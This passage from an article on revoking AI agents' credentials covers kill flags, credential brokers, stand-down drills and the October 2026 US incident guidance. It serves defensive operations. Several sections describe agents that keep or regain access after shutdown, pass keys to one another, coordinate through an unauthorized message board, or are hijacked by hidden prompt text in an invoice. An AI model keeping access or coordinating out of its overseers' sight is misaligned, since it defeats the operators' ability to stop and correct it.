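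| The alarm may be false | Keep the identity disabled | The agent can return without anyone rebuilding its permissions |
| An investigation is under way | Keep it until investigators have exported what they need | Deletion may remove permissions and settings that explain the logs |
| Other programs may depend on it | Keep it disabled for a trial period | A forgotten program will fail, and the operator can restore its access |
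| The agent has retired and all tests have passed | Delete it | Nobody needs it, and someone could reactivate it |
| An attacker controlled it or changed its permissions | Export the evidence, delete it and build a new identity | The operator may not find every change the attacker made |

Once the tests have passed and investigators have what they need, the company should delete the agent's keys even if it keeps the agent's identity, because a returning agent can use a new key.

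A disabled identity that is kept also needs an end date and a named person responsible for it. Otherwise it can easily become the kind of dormant identity South warned about. Deleting the identity does not stop a deployment template from creating another with the same permissions, so someone has to change the template as well.

### Preparing before an incident

Much of the difficulty of a revocation comes from earlier decisions, such as letting several programs share an identity. A company should give each agent its own identity and, as Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends in IT Brew, its own key at each outside service. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up charges, the company can then tell from the key which agent to stop.

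When credentials are short-lived, an operator has fewer to find. If the invoice agent's credentials lasted 15 minutes and the operator stopped issuing them at 10:05, the last would expire by 10:20, even if nobody knew how many copies existed. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies' 'Most Dangerous Insider Threat,' Experts Warn*, John Sahlin of the contractor GDIT calls this approach "zero persistent anything". Agents would get temporary permissions for specific tasks and no standing access. The operator still has to stop renewals, because an agent that can keep renewing a 15-minute credential indefinitely effectively has a permanent one.

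A record of all issued credentials should list what each one can reach, which programs use it, when it expires and where to revoke it. The list of programs may matter most, because people hesitate to disable a key when they don't know what will break. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, and the figure alone doesn't show why the owners left them active.

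For an existing agent without such a record, Bourgault recommends reviewing its last 60 days of activity. That is a good start, but it would miss a task the agent performs once a year. BeyondTrust's article, as summarized by Lebanon 24, proposes measuring readiness by how quickly an organization can identify every credential a given agent can use. An operator can time this before any incident occurs.

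Rehearsals show whether the record and the procedure work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization orders an agent to stop and then checks that it is inactive and can't access any systems. The article recommends testing agents together as well as individually. It cites the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 agents took part. A drill with a single agent would not reveal whether one agent can hand another its key or its unfinished task.

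A company can safely rehearse revoking the invoice agent's credentials on a test copy that pays made-up suppliers. Before the drill, one person could secretly create a second key for the test copy. If the responders finish without finding that key, they will know their inventory check doesn't work.

A discussion exercise can cover decisions that are hard to stage. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) describes a fictional booking company whose support agent starts editing the records of customers unrelated to its task. Company policy requires the agent's credential to expire every 90 days, but nobody added it to the rotation list. Participants have to act before they know whether the agent is faulty, a customer has tricked it, or an outsider has its key. For the first few minutes, the right response is the same in all three cases, because a deny policy blocks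 the credential whoever is using it.

The exercise should also settle who may order the revocation. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 11% said they automatically blocked an agent that stepped outside its job. According to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*, 38% waited for a person to approve the action and 24% only logged it. Waiting for approval is reasonable if someone can give it at night. A company could let software set the reversible kill flag and leave the deny policy to a named person on call.

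### How a credential broker changes the kill flag

A credential broker removes much of the work by keeping the keys away from the agent. With a broker, the invoice agent would pay a supplier as follows:

1. The agent sends the broker a request to pay, along with a token that works only at the broker.
2. The broker reads the kill flag and checks whether this agent may make this payment.
3. If both checks pass, the broker adds the real key and sends the request to the payment service.
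4. The broker returns the result to the agent without the key.

Once the operator sets the flag, the broker refuses any further request made with the agent's token, even if a thief has copied the token and is using it on a machine the company has never seen. The operator doesn't have to search the agent's machine, logs or backups for copies of the real key, because the agent never had it.

For resources that the agent can reach only through the broker, the flag therefore comes very close to true revocation. It doesn't stop requests already sent or payments already queued. The broker must also refuse requests that would return a new credential. If it forwarded a request to create an access key and passed the response back, the agent would have a key that works without the broker.

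Products differ on whether the agent can see the credential. Greene told IT Brew he had used Infisical, an open-source tool, as a kind of access broker that grants agents access on demand without making credentials directly visible to them. AWS's token vault in AgentCore gives tokens to the agent, so a flag on the vault would stop it from issuing new tokens but would not affect any the agent already has.

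The broker adds latency because every request passes through another program. If it added 20 milliseconds per request, a task with 200 requests would take four seconds longer. That hardly matters for an agent that spends several seconds waiting for its model at each step, but the added latency could slow down a program that copies thousands of small files.

The broker also adds a point of failure. If the broker and the payment service are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the agent can pay only about 99.8% of the time, which adds roughly 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Running several copies of the broker reduces the added downtime, but each copy has to read the current flag and refuse payments when it can't.

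The most serious drawback of a broker is that a thief who breaks into it may get every agent's keys at once. The breach of OpenCode's console showed how damaging it can be to store many people's keys in one place. A company can limit the damage by giving the broker short-lived credentials where services allow them, and by running separate brokers for payments and less sensitive work.

The broker should still use a different cloud identity for each agent, so the operator can revoke one agent's access in AWS if the broker fails or comes under attack.

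These drawbacks are probably worth accepting for an agent that can move money. An agent that only reads a product catalog can manage with its own identity and a credential that expires within minutes.

### What the October 2026 US guidance covers

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance on incidents involving AI agents. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. They call AI "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order requires in official communications.

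For the preparation stage, the agencies list credential management among the established security practices that incident response depends on. They recommend limiting an agent's access to what its tasks require, restricting the ways it could keep access after a shutdown, and building ways to quickly block, contain or terminate its activity. They also recommend drills, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. A company that follows this advice should expect an agent to find a forgotten key in a configuration file.

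The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the recommended response actions as revoking "accessed credentials", rebuilding compromised environments and closing hidden routes back in. "Accessed" covers keys that the agent picked up during an incident, as well as those the company gave it. Inc. Russia also lists revoking credentials among the response measures.

According to The National Law Review, the guidance calls for checking that monitoring, shutdown mechanisms and permission restrictions all work before an agent resumes. The guidance also suggests replaying the incident to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught it. For the invoice agent, that would mean repeating the suspicious payment in a test system before anyone sets the flag back to `true`.

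The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent, such as unauthorized financial transactions, that compromise its operator's rules or oversight. They treat actions caused by a malicious prompt as instructed. If hidden text in a supplier's invoice had hijacked the invoice agent, its payments would therefore not count as a control incident, but the operator would still need to revoke the same credentials.

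TechRadar's article criticizes the guidance for naming four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network) but not identities, OAuth grants or API tokens. Deployed agents act through these, and the records of their use are the ones an agent doesn't write itself. The criticism is fair for a company like the one in the invoice example, where the decisive evidence is in AWS's logs. Mitiga sells incident response services, so its co-founder has an interest in companies checking such logs.

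The agencies do refer readers to NIST IR 8587, a separate report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. On 2 November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants that May. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report identifies credential revocation, and containment based on an agent's permissions, as areas that need more attention. Participants pointed out that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach many connected services.

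NIST's ten principles for AI agent identity and authorization, published on 27 October, come closer to the preparation that a revocation needs. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST says that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.
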